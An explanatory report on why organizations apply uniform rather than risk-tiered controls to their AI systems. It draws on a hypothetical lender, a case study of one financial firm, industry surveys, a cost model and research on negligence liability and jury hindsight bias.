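# Why organizations prefer uniform AI controls over risk-proportionate ones

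## What are uniform and risk-proportionate AI controls, and do organizations really favour uniform ones?

AI controls are the rules, checks and technical safeguards that an organization applies to the AI systems it builds, buys or uses. They include approvals, tests before launch, activity logs, staff training and human review of a system's output. A bank or a city council may run dozens of AI systems, and the organization has to decide how much to check each one. Some tidy up emails, while others help decide who gets a mortgage or a benefit.

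A *uniform control* takes the same form and intensity for every AI use, whatever its risk. Whether a *risk-proportionate control* applies, and how heavily, depends on how likely the use is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Regulators tend to recommend risk-proportionate controls. In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk and wrote that controls should "be proportionate to the assessed risk materiality of AI usage". It issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

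Many people who work in AI governance say that organizations put every use of AI through the same process. They may be right, but hardly anyone has counted how many organizations do this.

### One lender, three AI systems

Northgate, an invented lender, has three AI systems. A summarizer turns recordings of internal meetings into notes. A chatbot answers customers' questions about fees and repayments. A loan-scoring model estimates how likely applicants are to default, and Northgate refuses those who score below a cut-off. A mistake in the notes wastes a few minutes or leads to an awkward email, and a wrong answer from the chatbot can cost a customer a late fee. A flaw in the scoring model can cause Northgate to wrongly refuse credit to thousands of people, perhaps more from one neighbourhood than another, and they may never learn why.

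Under a uniform policy, Northgate writes one set of controls and applies it to all three systems. Under a proportionate policy, it first sorts the systems into *risk tiers*, classes such as low, medium and high that determine which controls apply.

| Control | Uniform policy: all three systems | Low tier: meeting summarizer | Medium tier: chatbot | High tier: loan-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
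| Approval | AI committee | None; the team registers the tool | Compliance officer | AI committee |
| Test before launch | Standard accuracy test | Vendor's own results | Trial on past customer questions | Independent validation, including refusal rates by group of applicants |
| Human review | Monthly sample of outputs | The organizer reads the notes | Staff take over complaints and hardship cases | An underwriter looks at every refusal |
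| Records | Twenty-page file | One line in an inventory | Conversation logs | Full file and a log of each decision |

Sorting AI systems into risk tiers takes judgement. MAS examined selected banks in mid-2024 and described their methods in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Most of them rated an AI system on its impact (on the bank, its customers and others), its complexity, including the novelty of the use, and the bank's reliance on it, which grows with the system's autonomy and shrinks when a person checks the work. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to the tier. Northgate's summarizer runs on a large language model and is probably the most complex technology the bank uses, while its scoring model may be a modest collection of decision trees. But an employee reads the summarizer's notes before anyone acts on them, whereas Northgate turns people away because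 of their scores.

Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* when it burdens harmless cases and *under-inclusive* when it misses harmful ones. Northgate's uniform policy is both. The twenty-page file is over-inclusive for the summarizer, whose risks could be described in a paragraph. The standard accuracy test is under-inclusive for the scoring model, because a model can predict defaults well on average and still misjudge one group of applicants badly. Northgate could fix the under-inclusiveness by applying the controls the scoring model needs to all three systems, but that would make the policy more over-inclusive.

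With tiered controls, the difficulty shifts to assigning each use to the right tier. *Under-classification* means putting a dangerous use in a tier that is too low, or leaving it outside the rules altogether, and it can happen even when the original rating was correct. Rai, a company lawyer, describes in the opinion piece *Taming generative AI* how staff adopt a tool for drafting or summarizing and later use it on personnel matters, sometimes without a deliberate decision. Northgate's summarizer would no longer belong in the low tier the first time a manager used it on a disciplinary hearing, but the inventory would still list it as low-risk.

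Uniform rules avoid this trouble and also offer what the political scientist James C. Scott called *legibility* in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Governments gain legibility when they simplify the things they rule until a distant official can count them. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, for example, foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, so that an official could work out the timber stock from a table. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy.

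The legibility of an AI control is how easily an outsider can check whether people followed it. If Northgate uses uniform controls, an auditor counts three systems and three files. If it uses tiered controls, the auditor finds three different sets of papers and has to judge whether the chatbot belonged in the middle tier, which takes some knowledge of chatbots and lending. The count is easier to defend, but it doesn't show whether the scoring model treats applicants fairly.

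### FinCo: tiers on paper, one queue in practice

An organization can also have *nominal tiering*, where tiers exist on paper but every use goes through much the same process in practice. The fullest account of this in AI governance is in *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a briefing by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026) for the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (CISR). In 2025, they interviewed seventeen leaders at a global financial services firm they call FinCo.

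FinCo's employees began using generative AI in late 2022, mostly to draft client messages, summarize reports and write marketing copy with tools the firm had not approved. Executives feared data breaches and moved quickly. The board asked for a comprehensive AI policy, which took close to a year and involved hundreds of people. The firm also set up AI review committees and, following standard practice, assigned proposals to them by risk rating. Regional committees met monthly to consider low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to consider high-risk ones.

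A year later the new policy was out of date and low-risk proposals were waiting months for approval. One prototype of an AI agent, rated low-risk and involving no sensitive data, waited six months. Besides the committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each had their own criteria, and nobody coordinated them. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, low-risk proposals moved no faster than high-stakes ones.

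FinCo required employees to get sign-off from both the legal team and a review committee before opening even FinGPT, the internal platform it had built so that staff could try out approved language models safely. FinGPT already blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal details. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began pitching directly to business leaders who were making no progress through official channels. *Shadow AI*, the use of AI tools that the organization has not approved, became more common than before the reforms, and the board ordered a redesign.

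This is a good illustration but weak evidence about other organizations. It covers one anonymous firm, so outsiders cannot check the account. The interviewees were leaders, and the briefing gives no count of shadow AI use, no typical waiting time for each tier (only one six-month example), and no account of what the reviews prevented, if anything. CISR also has an interest in the subject, because its member organizations, including large banks and consultancies, fund it, and the briefing uses FinCo to introduce CISR's own lighter alternative. Burnham's *Balance AI innovation and risk with 'minimum viable governance'*, an article on MIT Sloan's website, retells the argument for managers, but it draws on the same research and adds no second case.

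FinCo chose tiered controls, wrote them down and routed proposals by tier. It still ended up with uniform controls because its committees were overloaded, its reviewers did not coordinate and nobody had thought to remove a second permission.

Consultants describe something similar as a general pattern. Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, write for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that companies rushed into AI risk programmes and ended up with "one-size-fits-all processes and duplicative reviews". They say several departments review the same submission and often reach different conclusions, while low-risk requests use up attention that high-risk projects need. They suggest that at least 75 per cent of requests could conceivably go through a self-service lane, with a full strategic review for only 5 to 15 per cent. Those figures are BCG's estimate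 of what is possible, and the article offers no data on how many companies have the problem. The description is consistent with FinCo, but it comes from consultants who sell advice on fixing the problem and mostly meet companies in difficulty.

### Counting bans, policies and tiers

The bluntest uniform control is a ban, which is also easy to count. *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* (2026), from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, indicates that German companies do not generally favour bans. It reports a March and April 2026 survey of around 1,500 companies, a representative sample of manufacturing and what ZEW calls the information economy (IT, media and knowledge-intensive services).

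| Company's approach to generative AI | Information economy | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Provides tools to staff | almost 60% | 30% |
| Allows use without providing tools | 16% | 23% |
| Tolerates use, with no clear guidelines | 22% | 39% |
| Prohibits use | 4% | 8% |

A year earlier, Security Magazine's *97% of companies block or restrict generative AI usage* (2025) reported a very different figure, from a survey by Fortanix, a security vendor. The two figures hardly conflict, because "restrict" covers both a company that lets staff use a chatbot for everything except customer data and one with carefully graded tiers. The headline doesn't prove that blanket bans are common, since it combines companies that block generative AI with those that only restrict it. The same article also reports that 97 per cent of those surveyed planned to buy or build generative AI.

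Roughly two in five German manufacturers tolerate generative AI but have given their staff no clear guidelines (third row). This is far more common in Germany than prohibition, and it is not a uniform control by the definition above because there is no control to apply.

Other surveys also find gaps in AI policy. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, reported in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) that 38 per cent of respondents' organizations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 per cent a year before. Another 30 per cent had a limited policy, and 25 per cent had no active one. Insurers seem somewhat further ahead. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, and 49 per cent had a dedicated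 AI policy, compared with a quarter in 2023. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy Report 2026* (2026) found that most organizations in Ireland report minimal oversight of their AI, and that large ones are no further ahead on AI policy than small ones.

This evidence does not show whether existing policies are uniform, since a "comprehensive" policy may contain five tiers or none. The ISACA poll's only figure on a uniform control is for training, with 33 per cent of respondents saying that their organization trains all employees on AI, up from 22 per cent. But an organization can train everyone and still tier its other controls. Many tiered programmes have a *uniform floor*, a small set of controls that applies to every use, and add further controls by tier.

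The selected banks that MAS examined mostly worked this way. They set baseline standards for all AI and added stricter ones for higher-risk systems. Before launch, higher-risk systems needed an independent validation or review, while for lower-risk systems most banks required only a peer review scaled to the risk. This is the closest thing to data on tiering, and it suggests that uniform controls are not the norm. But MAS chose the banks and set out to collect good practices, so its findings probably make the industry look better than it is. The paper also deals mainly with standards and processes, on which FinCo would have looked tiered too, and does not compare how long proposals in each tier had to wait.

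Individual companies also describe their AI controls as risk-proportionate. The payment company Mastercard is one of seven case studies in Fuelle and Sentinella's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. Mastercard says it screens its AI initiatives, concentrates its specialists on the riskier ones, and sends anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders.

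The largest dataset is also the hardest to interpret, because it covers only practices that companies report. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies and record a practice only where the text stated it explicitly. Companies could then correct and supplement the entries. Some 40 per cent reported oversight of AI by the board or one of its committees, but only 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 72 per cent reported no impact assessment of any kind for AI. Impact assessments are one of the ordinary ways to find out which uses are dangerous, so a company that makes none has little basis for matching its controls to risk. But many companies may assess their AI without publishing the fact, so 72 per cent is best read as an upper limit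 on the share that make no assessment.

### Policy, drift and not knowing

The evidence doesn't establish that most organizations prefer uniform controls. No survey here tested this by asking whether a low-risk use faces fewer approvals, fewer documents and a shorter wait than a high-risk one in the same organization. The supporting evidence is one detailed case, a consultancy's generalization and the testimony of practitioners such as Rai, who names outright bans and sprawling enterprise-wide frameworks as two common reflexes. On the other side, a regulator found that most of the banks it examined use tiers, and in several surveys the more common problem is having few controls or none. Because a company without a review process cannot have a uniform one, the claim is more plausible for large, regulated organizations that have such a process than for organizations in general.

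The word "prefer" also covers three different situations, and the evidence for each is different.

*Uniformity by policy* is a preference in the ordinary sense, because somebody decided that every use should get the same treatment and wrote it down. Examples include a ban on generative AI and a rule that every AI purchase goes to the same committee. The German survey suggests that total bans are rare. It is unknown how many organizations send everything to one committee. The IAPP survey found in spring 2024 that 39 per cent of organizations had an AI governance committee, but a committee may review every proposal or only the worrying ones.

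*Uniformity by drift* occurred at FinCo, where the policy had tiers but daily work gradually eroded them. This kind is the hardest to detect from outside, because a questionnaire about written policy will miss it and the people who could report it are the ones waiting in the queue. FinCo is the only documented example here. We don't know whether it is typical, but the conditions behind it (too many proposals, committees that meet on a fixed calendar, several departments with a veto) are not unusual.

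*Uniformity from lack of capacity to classify* arises when an organization would sort its AI uses by risk if it could. Risk tiers can help Northgate only if someone there knows that the scoring model is the dangerous one, and why. The evidence for this explanation is broad but circumstantial. The IAPP survey drew more than 670 respondents from 45 countries, and 49 per cent named a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies as an obstacle to delivering AI governance. The same share named a lack of understanding of the organization's obligations, and 64 per cent were dissatisfied with the governance budget. Knowledge may have improved since those answers were given in 2024, but the systems have also become harder to judge. In April 2026 Australia's financial supervisor, APRA (2026), warned that governance and risk management at a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees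 it had examined in late 2025 were not keeping pace with the speed and complexity of adoption. If institutions of that size struggle to keep up, a mid-sized lender may well use the same form for every system because it cannot tell which one needs a longer form.

The three cases look alike from the outside, because the summarizer and the scoring model wait in the same queue, but they call for different remedies. Northgate can repeal a uniform policy in an afternoon. To correct drift, it would have to measure waiting times by tier and remove the sign-offs that a low rating was supposed to spare people. If nobody can rate the systems, new tiers would only add guesses to the inventory, and treating all the systems the same may be more honest until somebody learns to tell them apart.

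## When is one rule for every use better than sorting uses by risk?

Sorting AI uses by risk takes time, and the people who do it make mistakes. Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they choose between one broad law and many narrow ones. The best-known economic analysis of their problem is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. He later wrote in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) that the benefits of detailed rules also matter inside firms, so it is fair to try applying his reasoning to a company's AI policy.

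### Rules and standards

For Kaplow, a *rule* has its content set before anyone acts, while a *standard* gets its content afterwards, when a judge or other official decides what it required. A law that lists the chemicals nobody may release into the water supply is a rule, whereas one that forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves the courts to decide which ones count is a standard.

A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to settle the details in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people must guess what it requires and an official must work out the answer for each case. The cheaper choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a detailed testing rule would cost Northgate 40,000 to write and 200 to apply to each AI system, while a one-line standard ("test the system adequately") would cost 4,000 to write and 1,000 to apply. The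 costs are equal at 45 systems, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. Teams can also look up a rule before they launch anything, which makes them more likely to comply.

None of this settles whether Northgate should treat the summarizer and the scoring model alike. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question. People often assume that rules are blunt and standards subtle, and he disagrees. A tax code is far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if someone simply asked it how much tax a person should pay. A reviewer with an afternoon to spare will also ignore much of what an open-ended standard allows her to consider. Either kind of command can be uniform or risk-proportionate:

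| | Same for every use | Differs by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rule (content in advance) | Every AI system must pass the standard accuracy test | Lending models need independent validation; meeting tools need only the vendor's results |
| Standard (content afterwards) | Every team must take reasonable care, and an auditor later holds them all to one benchmark | Every team must take care that suits the risk, and an auditor later decides what the risk called for |

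The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and mostly sets its rules by level, but its requirements still do not fit every case. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the Act both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, partly because a process that suits credit scoring in a bank may be wrong for content moderation on a platform.

In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995), Kaplow showed that extra detail in a rule is most worthwhile when acts differ widely in the harm they do and telling them apart takes little effort. One of his examples is a complicated set of rules about the roads on which lorries may carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never carry any and can ignore the rules, while the few who regularly do will study them. The detail creates little work because only the people who need it have to learn it. It would create far more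 if an official had to examine every driver. An AI inventory with a risk rating for each entry is closer to that case, because Northgate has to put work into rating even the summarizer, where the answer is obvious.

Detailed rules achieve little if the people who apply them ignore the detail. Kaplow points out that when adjudicators assign acts to categories more or less at random, the effect is much the same as if the law had drawn no distinctions. FinCo's risk tiers had the same weakness.

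### Strategic behaviour under standards

Kaplow's 1992 analysis assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops that assumption. In its example, a regulator decides how much capital banks must hold as a cushion against losses. More capital makes the whole system safer, but it costs some banks much more than others, and only the bank knows its own cost. The regulator can set a rule by announcing a threshold at the start. Or it can use a standard, where it tells banks to take due care, watches what they do and then sets the threshold, and banks that guessed wrong have to pay to adjust.

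If adjusting is expensive, a single large bank can exploit the standard by starting with low capital, because it knows that the regulator will not think it worthwhile to force an increase later. A rule prevents this. Many small banks cannot exploit the standard in this way, since no single bank can move the threshold, and the regulator can learn from their choices how costly capital is across the industry. In one worked example with many banks, the standard yields some net benefit, while even the best rule yields none. A standard is therefore sometimes better, particularly when adjustment is cheap and the regulator knows little about costs.

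Northgate's lending division resembles the large bank. If told only to "take adequate care", it could launch the scoring model after light testing, rebuild its work around the model, and then tell the AI committee that a proper validation would mean suspending new loans. This is a reason to decide early, but it doesn't favour a uniform rule. In Kotowski and colleagues' model, even the standard ends in one threshold for all the banks, so the comparison is about when the threshold is set. A tiered rule that required validation of lending models before launch would stop the lending division just as well.

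A vague uniform standard may have the advantage of producing different levels of care without anyone having to rate each use. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2026) considers a law that asks everyone for reasonable care without saying how much that is. People judge what is reasonable partly from their own circumstances. Someone who finds precautions cheap assumes that other people do too, expects a demanding standard and takes more care. Uncertainty about where liability stops also keeps people from all doing the same bare minimum. A one-sentence AI policy could work in the same way, but the people in the model differ in what care costs them, not in how much harm they could do. A team that found fairness testing expensive would do less of it, even if its system decided who got a mortgage.

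### A model of tiering

The model below uses invented values to illustrate the choice between uniform and tiered controls. Real values would be hard to find because, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework for regulating AI has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms.

An organization has many AI uses, some dangerous and the rest safe, and one control, such as an independent review. It can apply the control to every use, or it can rate each use by risk and apply the control only to the high-risk tier.

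| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of uses that are dangerous | 0.05 |
| H | Harm from a dangerous use with no control | 1,000,000 |
| c | Cost of the control, per use | 10,000 |
| k | Cost of rating a use | 500 |
| s | Share of dangerous uses that raters put in the high tier | 0.9 |
| t | Share of safe uses that raters put in the low tier | 0.9 |
| e_u | Share of harm the control prevents when every use gets it | 0.5 |
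| e_t | Share of harm the control prevents when only the high tier gets it | 0.5 |

Under the uniform policy the organization pays c for each use, and expected harm of pH(1 − e_u) remains. Under the tiered policy it pays k to rate each use. It then pays c only for the dangerous uses that raters caught, a share of ps, and the safe ones that they rated too high, a share of (1 − p)(1 − t). The remaining harm is pH(1 − s·e_t), because a control cannot help with a dangerous use that never receives it. Subtracting the total for tiering from the total for uniformity leaves the net gain from tiering, per use:

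pH(s·e_t − e_u) + c[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t] − k

The part that begins with pH is the extra harm that tiering prevents, and it is negative if tiering prevents less harm than a uniform rule. The expression in square brackets is the share of uses that skip the control, so multiplying it by c gives the money saved.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 uses are dangerous and would cause 50 million in harm without controls. The uniform policy spends 10 million on controls and prevents half of that harm, for a total cost of 35 million. The tiered policy spends 0.5 million on rating the uses. Its high tier contains 45 dangerous uses and 95 safe ones, and controls on those 140 cost 1.4 million. The remaining harm is 27.5 million, which brings the total to 29.4 million. The tiered policy therefore costs 5.6 million less, or 5,600 less per use.

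Tiering is the better choice overall here, though less safe, because it saves 8.1 million in administration and allows 2.5 million more in harm. The organization keeps the saving, while outsiders such as Northgate's loan applicants may bear much of the harm. An organization that considered only its own spending would therefore favor tiering even more strongly. Administrative cost alone cannot explain why a firm in this position would choose uniform controls.

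The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Change to the values | Extra harm prevented by tiering | Saved on controls | Cost of rating | Net gain per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2,500 | 8,600 | 500 | 5,600 |
| s = 0.6 | −10,000 | 8,750 | 500 | −1,750 |
| H = 5,000,000 | −12,500 | 8,600 | 500 | −4,400 |
| e_u = 0.4 | 2,500 | 8,600 | 500 | 10,600 |
| H = 5,000,000 and e_u = 0.4 | 12,500 | 8,600 | 500 | 20,600 |

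Tiering does worse than a uniform rule once s falls below about 0.67, meaning raters miss more than about a third of the dangerous uses. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 gains 2,450 per use, nearly five times what the organization spends on rating, so good rating is worth paying for. But it may be hard to achieve. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study, done while the AI Act was still a draft, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 practitioners at one large company classify AI systems under the final Act. The practitioners struggled with the legal definitions, but clear explanations and practical examples helped.

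The best policy also depends on the share of uses that are dangerous. With the starting values above, controlling everything is best if more than about 15 per cent of uses are dangerous, and having neither ratings nor controls is best if fewer than about one in 300 are. Between those points, sorting is best. Doctors face much the same choice when they suspect tuberculosis. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that they can treat without testing, test first, or do neither. If the disease is likely enough, the test is pointless, because even a negative result would not persuade the doctor to withhold treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits Pauker and Kassirer with the two probabilities at which the best choice changes. Both depend on the test's accuracy, much as the results here depend on s and t.

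Few organizations could say where they stand on that scale. The AI Act's high-risk category is a legal label that need not match p, and even the share of systems that fall into it is uncertain. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, which classified the riskiest use at each of 628 German AI start-ups, urges EU officials to revisit their assumptions about that share.

### When tiering is safer

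Tiering prevents more harm than uniform control exactly when s·e_t exceeds e_u. The costs of controls and ratings don't affect this comparison. Greater potential harm widens the gap between the two approaches but doesn't change which one prevents more. With e_u at 0.5, raising H to 5 million makes tiering 10,000 per use worse, but with e_u at 0.4 the same rise makes it 10,000 better. High stakes are therefore a sound argument against tiers only if s·e_t is less than e_u.

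Tiering cannot be safer if the control works equally well under both policies, because a uniform control reaches every dangerous use, while raters sorting uses by risk will nearly always miss a few. Tiering is safer only if the control works better when fewer uses receive it, and by enough to offset those misses. If raters catch 90 per cent of dangerous uses (s = 0.9), the control has to work more than 11 per cent better.

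Sorting uses by risk might improve human review. Reviewers with 140 uses to examine instead of 1,000 have about seven times as long for each, and they can ask questions that suit a lending model. But this applies much more to human attention than to software. FinGPT's masking of personal details presumably worked as well on the thousandth conversation as on the first, so applying it uniformly would not have made it less effective. We would need evidence to know how much reviewers' work suffers when they have to review everything.

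An organization can also raise e_t deliberately. In the starting case, tiering frees 8.1 million, nearly 58,000 for each of the 140 uses under review. If spending part of that money raised e_t from 0.5 to 0.56, tiering would become slightly safer than uniform control and might well remain cheaper. A firm that keeps all the savings remains less safe than it would be under uniform control. Since e_t cannot exceed 1, a tiered policy whose s is lower than e_u is less safe than uniform control however good its reviews are.

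### What the model leaves out

The model treats s as a fixed number, but people who want a low rating can push it down. *General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2004) describes a rule-maker who depends on the regulated parties for information. Each party pays for its own precautions and benefits from everyone else's. When every activity has its own rule, each party lobbies for less care in its own activity. When one rule covers them all, arguing for less care also reduces a party's protection from the others, so it has less reason to distort the facts. The single rule may therefore do better overall even if it fits individual activities badly. The paper's rule-maker believes whatever it hears, which probably overstates the effect. But the team that built Northgate's scoring model knows the most about it and would gain the most from a low rating.

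Dangerous uses also differ in how much harm they could do, but the model assigns them all the same H. Raters who catch nine out of ten dangerous uses have still done poorly if the one they miss is the scoring model. It would be better to measure s as the share of potential harm that ends up in the high tier.

The comparison also leaves out blame. Under the tiered policy, five dangerous uses have no controls because someone rated each of them low. Under the uniform policy, those five uses go through the same review as everything else. A manager who expects to answer for a bad rating might prefer uniformity even at a cost of 5,600 per use, particularly since the firm pays that cost rather than the manager.

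Finally, a use's risk can change after it is rated. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports a common criticism of the AI Act, that a system's tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list rather than on how likely or severe the harm is in context. Suppose that in the model, twelve of the 855 safe uses in the low tier become dangerous and nobody notices, as could happen with Northgate's summarizer. The tiered policy still prevents 22.5 million of harm, but with 62 dangerous uses, a uniform control would prevent 31 million. That difference of 8.5 million exceeds the 8.1 million that tiering saves, so twelve unnoticed changes among 1,000 uses are enough to make the uniform control the better policy. Rating every use again each year would catch some of these changes but cost another 500 per use.

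## How does the threat of liability push organizations towards uniform rules?

Fear of lawsuits can push an organization away from risk-proportionate controls, even though such controls fit negligence law. The law makes people pay for harm they cause through too little care, and it requires more care when the danger is greater. A lender that tests its loan-scoring model thoroughly and lets a meeting summarizer through is doing roughly what the law requires. But a lender with risk tiers has put that decision in writing, and a court would look at it only after something had gone wrong.

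### What negligence law asks for

In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand turned the idea of reasonable care into a formula. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss if the accident happens (L).

In *What Juries Can't Do Well*, Hastie and Viscusi apply the formula to an invented railway that could repair a dangerous stretch of track for $2.3 million. An accident there would cost $24 million. If the probability of an accident is 25 per cent, the expected loss is $6 million, so the railway should make the repair. The repair is not worthwhile if the probability is below about 9.6 per cent.

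The same sum for Northgate, again with invented figures, assumes that independent validation costs 30,000 per system and would prevent the whole loss:

| System | P | L | P × L | P × L if P is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summarizer | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Chatbot | 4% | 500,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Loan-scoring model | 5% | 8,000,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |

Under Hand's test, Northgate has to validate the scoring model but not the other two. Validating all three would cost 60,000 more and would not help Northgate in a lawsuit about the scoring model.

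The last column assumes a jury that, knowing the accident happened, thinks it was twice as likely as it really was. The chatbot now fails the test, so Northgate looks negligent for a choice that was reasonable at the time. Hindsight bias therefore gives firms a reason to treat borderline systems as dangerous, but it cannot explain why a firm would validate the summarizer, which still passes easily.

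A customer harmed by an unchecked tool may well sue Northgate, but nobody sues because a harmless tool waited six months for approval. A company lawyer who learns from court cases will therefore see many examples of too little control and hardly any of too much.

### A record that the firm saw the risk

To put a system in the low tier, someone at Northgate has to write that it could cause harm and that the firm chose a lighter control anyway. A uniform policy doesn't require that statement. The statement could matter a good deal in American courts, where juries can add punitive damages to ordinary compensation to punish the defendant. The jury instructions in Hastie and Viscusi's study allow punitive damages for recklessness if the defendant was conscious of a grave danger and disregarded it, and a risk analysis is good evidence that the defendant was conscious of the danger.

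*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) describes two large jury awards against car makers. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the risk of fires with the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, but decided that the existing latch posed no significant risk. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with a child's death, rather than weighing the cost for all the vehicles against the small chance of an accident in each.

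Viscusi tested this on almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident in which the company had decided against a safety improvement. The versions differed in whether the company had first carried out a risk analysis and, if so, what kind. Under Hand's formula, a sound analysis showing that the improvement cost more than it was worth would have cleared the company even of negligence. But Viscusi reports that sound analyses did not make punitive damages less likely.

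Companies in the experiment faced even larger penalties when they followed government agencies in using a higher value for preventing a death. Agencies base this value on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $900 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $9 million. Viscusi attributes the larger penalties to *anchoring*, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. Jurors who wanted to punish the company seem to have started from its own figure. This result is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly will find more safety improvements worth buying.

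In the discussion-paper version of his study, Viscusi wrote that analyses of risk and cost make punitive awards more frequent, but in the published abstract he claimed only that sound analyses don't make them less likely. Even the weaker claim is enough to trouble a company lawyer, because it means that careful analysis gives the company no protection against a punitive award. In later experiments reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors still punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but that the size of the awards varied with how the economic analysis was presented at trial.

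None of these experiments compared a tiered policy with a uniform one. A firm that chose a uniform policy after a cost-benefit analysis would have the same awkward document in its files, and a tiered policy doesn't have to put a price on anyone's injury. It could instead record "low risk, because the organizer reads the notes before anyone uses them". The experiments suggest that it is dangerous to write "validation costs 30,000 and we expect to pay out 20,000", but they provide much less evidence about the first kind of explanation.

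### Is it hindsight, or a moral objection?

Viscusi attributed his results to *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted the results but doubted that they showed hindsight bias. To show it, an experimenter has to compare people who know the outcome with people who don't, and everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew about the accident. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun also points out that Viscusi gave no evidence that jurors who read about a risk analysis thought the accident was more probable than the other jurors did.

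MacCoun offers another possibility, that ordinary people and risk analysts disagree about right and wrong. He recalls the uproar over the Ford Pinto. Ford decided against a safety change that would have cost eleven dollars per car, although it expected the change to prevent almost two hundred deaths by burning. Many people who understand the arithmetic still find that decision repugnant. If he is right, warning jurors about hindsight will not help Northgate much. Northgate would do better to avoid trading people's injuries against its own costs, which it can do while keeping its tiers.

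Hastie and Viscusi tested the effect of hindsight in 1998, using the railway from the example above. They gave 277 citizens and 95 state judges a summary of the facts. Some learned only that a federal safety board had ordered the railway to stop running trains until it improved the track, and had to decide whether to lift the order. Others learned that the trains had kept running legally and that an accident had polluted a river, and had to decide whether the railway should pay punitive damages. Among citizens, 33 per cent of the first group would have kept the order, and 67 per cent of the second would have awarded damages. Among judges, the figures were 15 and 25 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of that size.

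In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, the legal scholar Richard Lempert (1999) argued that the experiment was too flawed to support these conclusions. The two groups had read different facts. Only the people who did not know of an accident read that most derailments do little damage and that a train usually has a single tank car of detergent among a hundred or so cars. The group that knew of the accident read instead that the railway had already been found negligent, and would probably have judged it more harshly even without hindsight bias. Unlike real jurors, the participants also did not deliberate.

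Lempert also went back to the unpublished data. Hastie and Viscusi had combined people asked to answer as citizens with people asked to answer as jurors. Among the mock jurors alone, the share against the railway rose from 37 to 59 per cent with hindsight, much less than the doubling in the article. The effects of hindsight on jurors and judges look even more similar in their estimates of how likely the accident had been. The average estimate rose by 19 points for mock jurors, from 37 to 56 per cent, and by 16 points for judges, from 20 to 36 per cent. Moving such cases from juries to judges might therefore do little to reduce the effect of hindsight.

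Exxon, which was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, helped pay for the railway study. Lempert thought this was a reason to check the work closely but not to dismiss it.

His most useful argument for thinking about AI is that hindsight often improves an estimate. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, people knew more about the risk of launching in cold weather, and it was sensible to raise their estimates. Hindsight is more clearly misleading when good figures already exist. If a vaccine has caused one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses, a jury that puts the risk higher is wrong, and the manufacturer can show the jury the record. Northgate has no such record for a chatbot that it launched in March. If it rates the chatbot low-risk and a customer is harmed, it will struggle to prove that the harm was as unlikely as it had thought.

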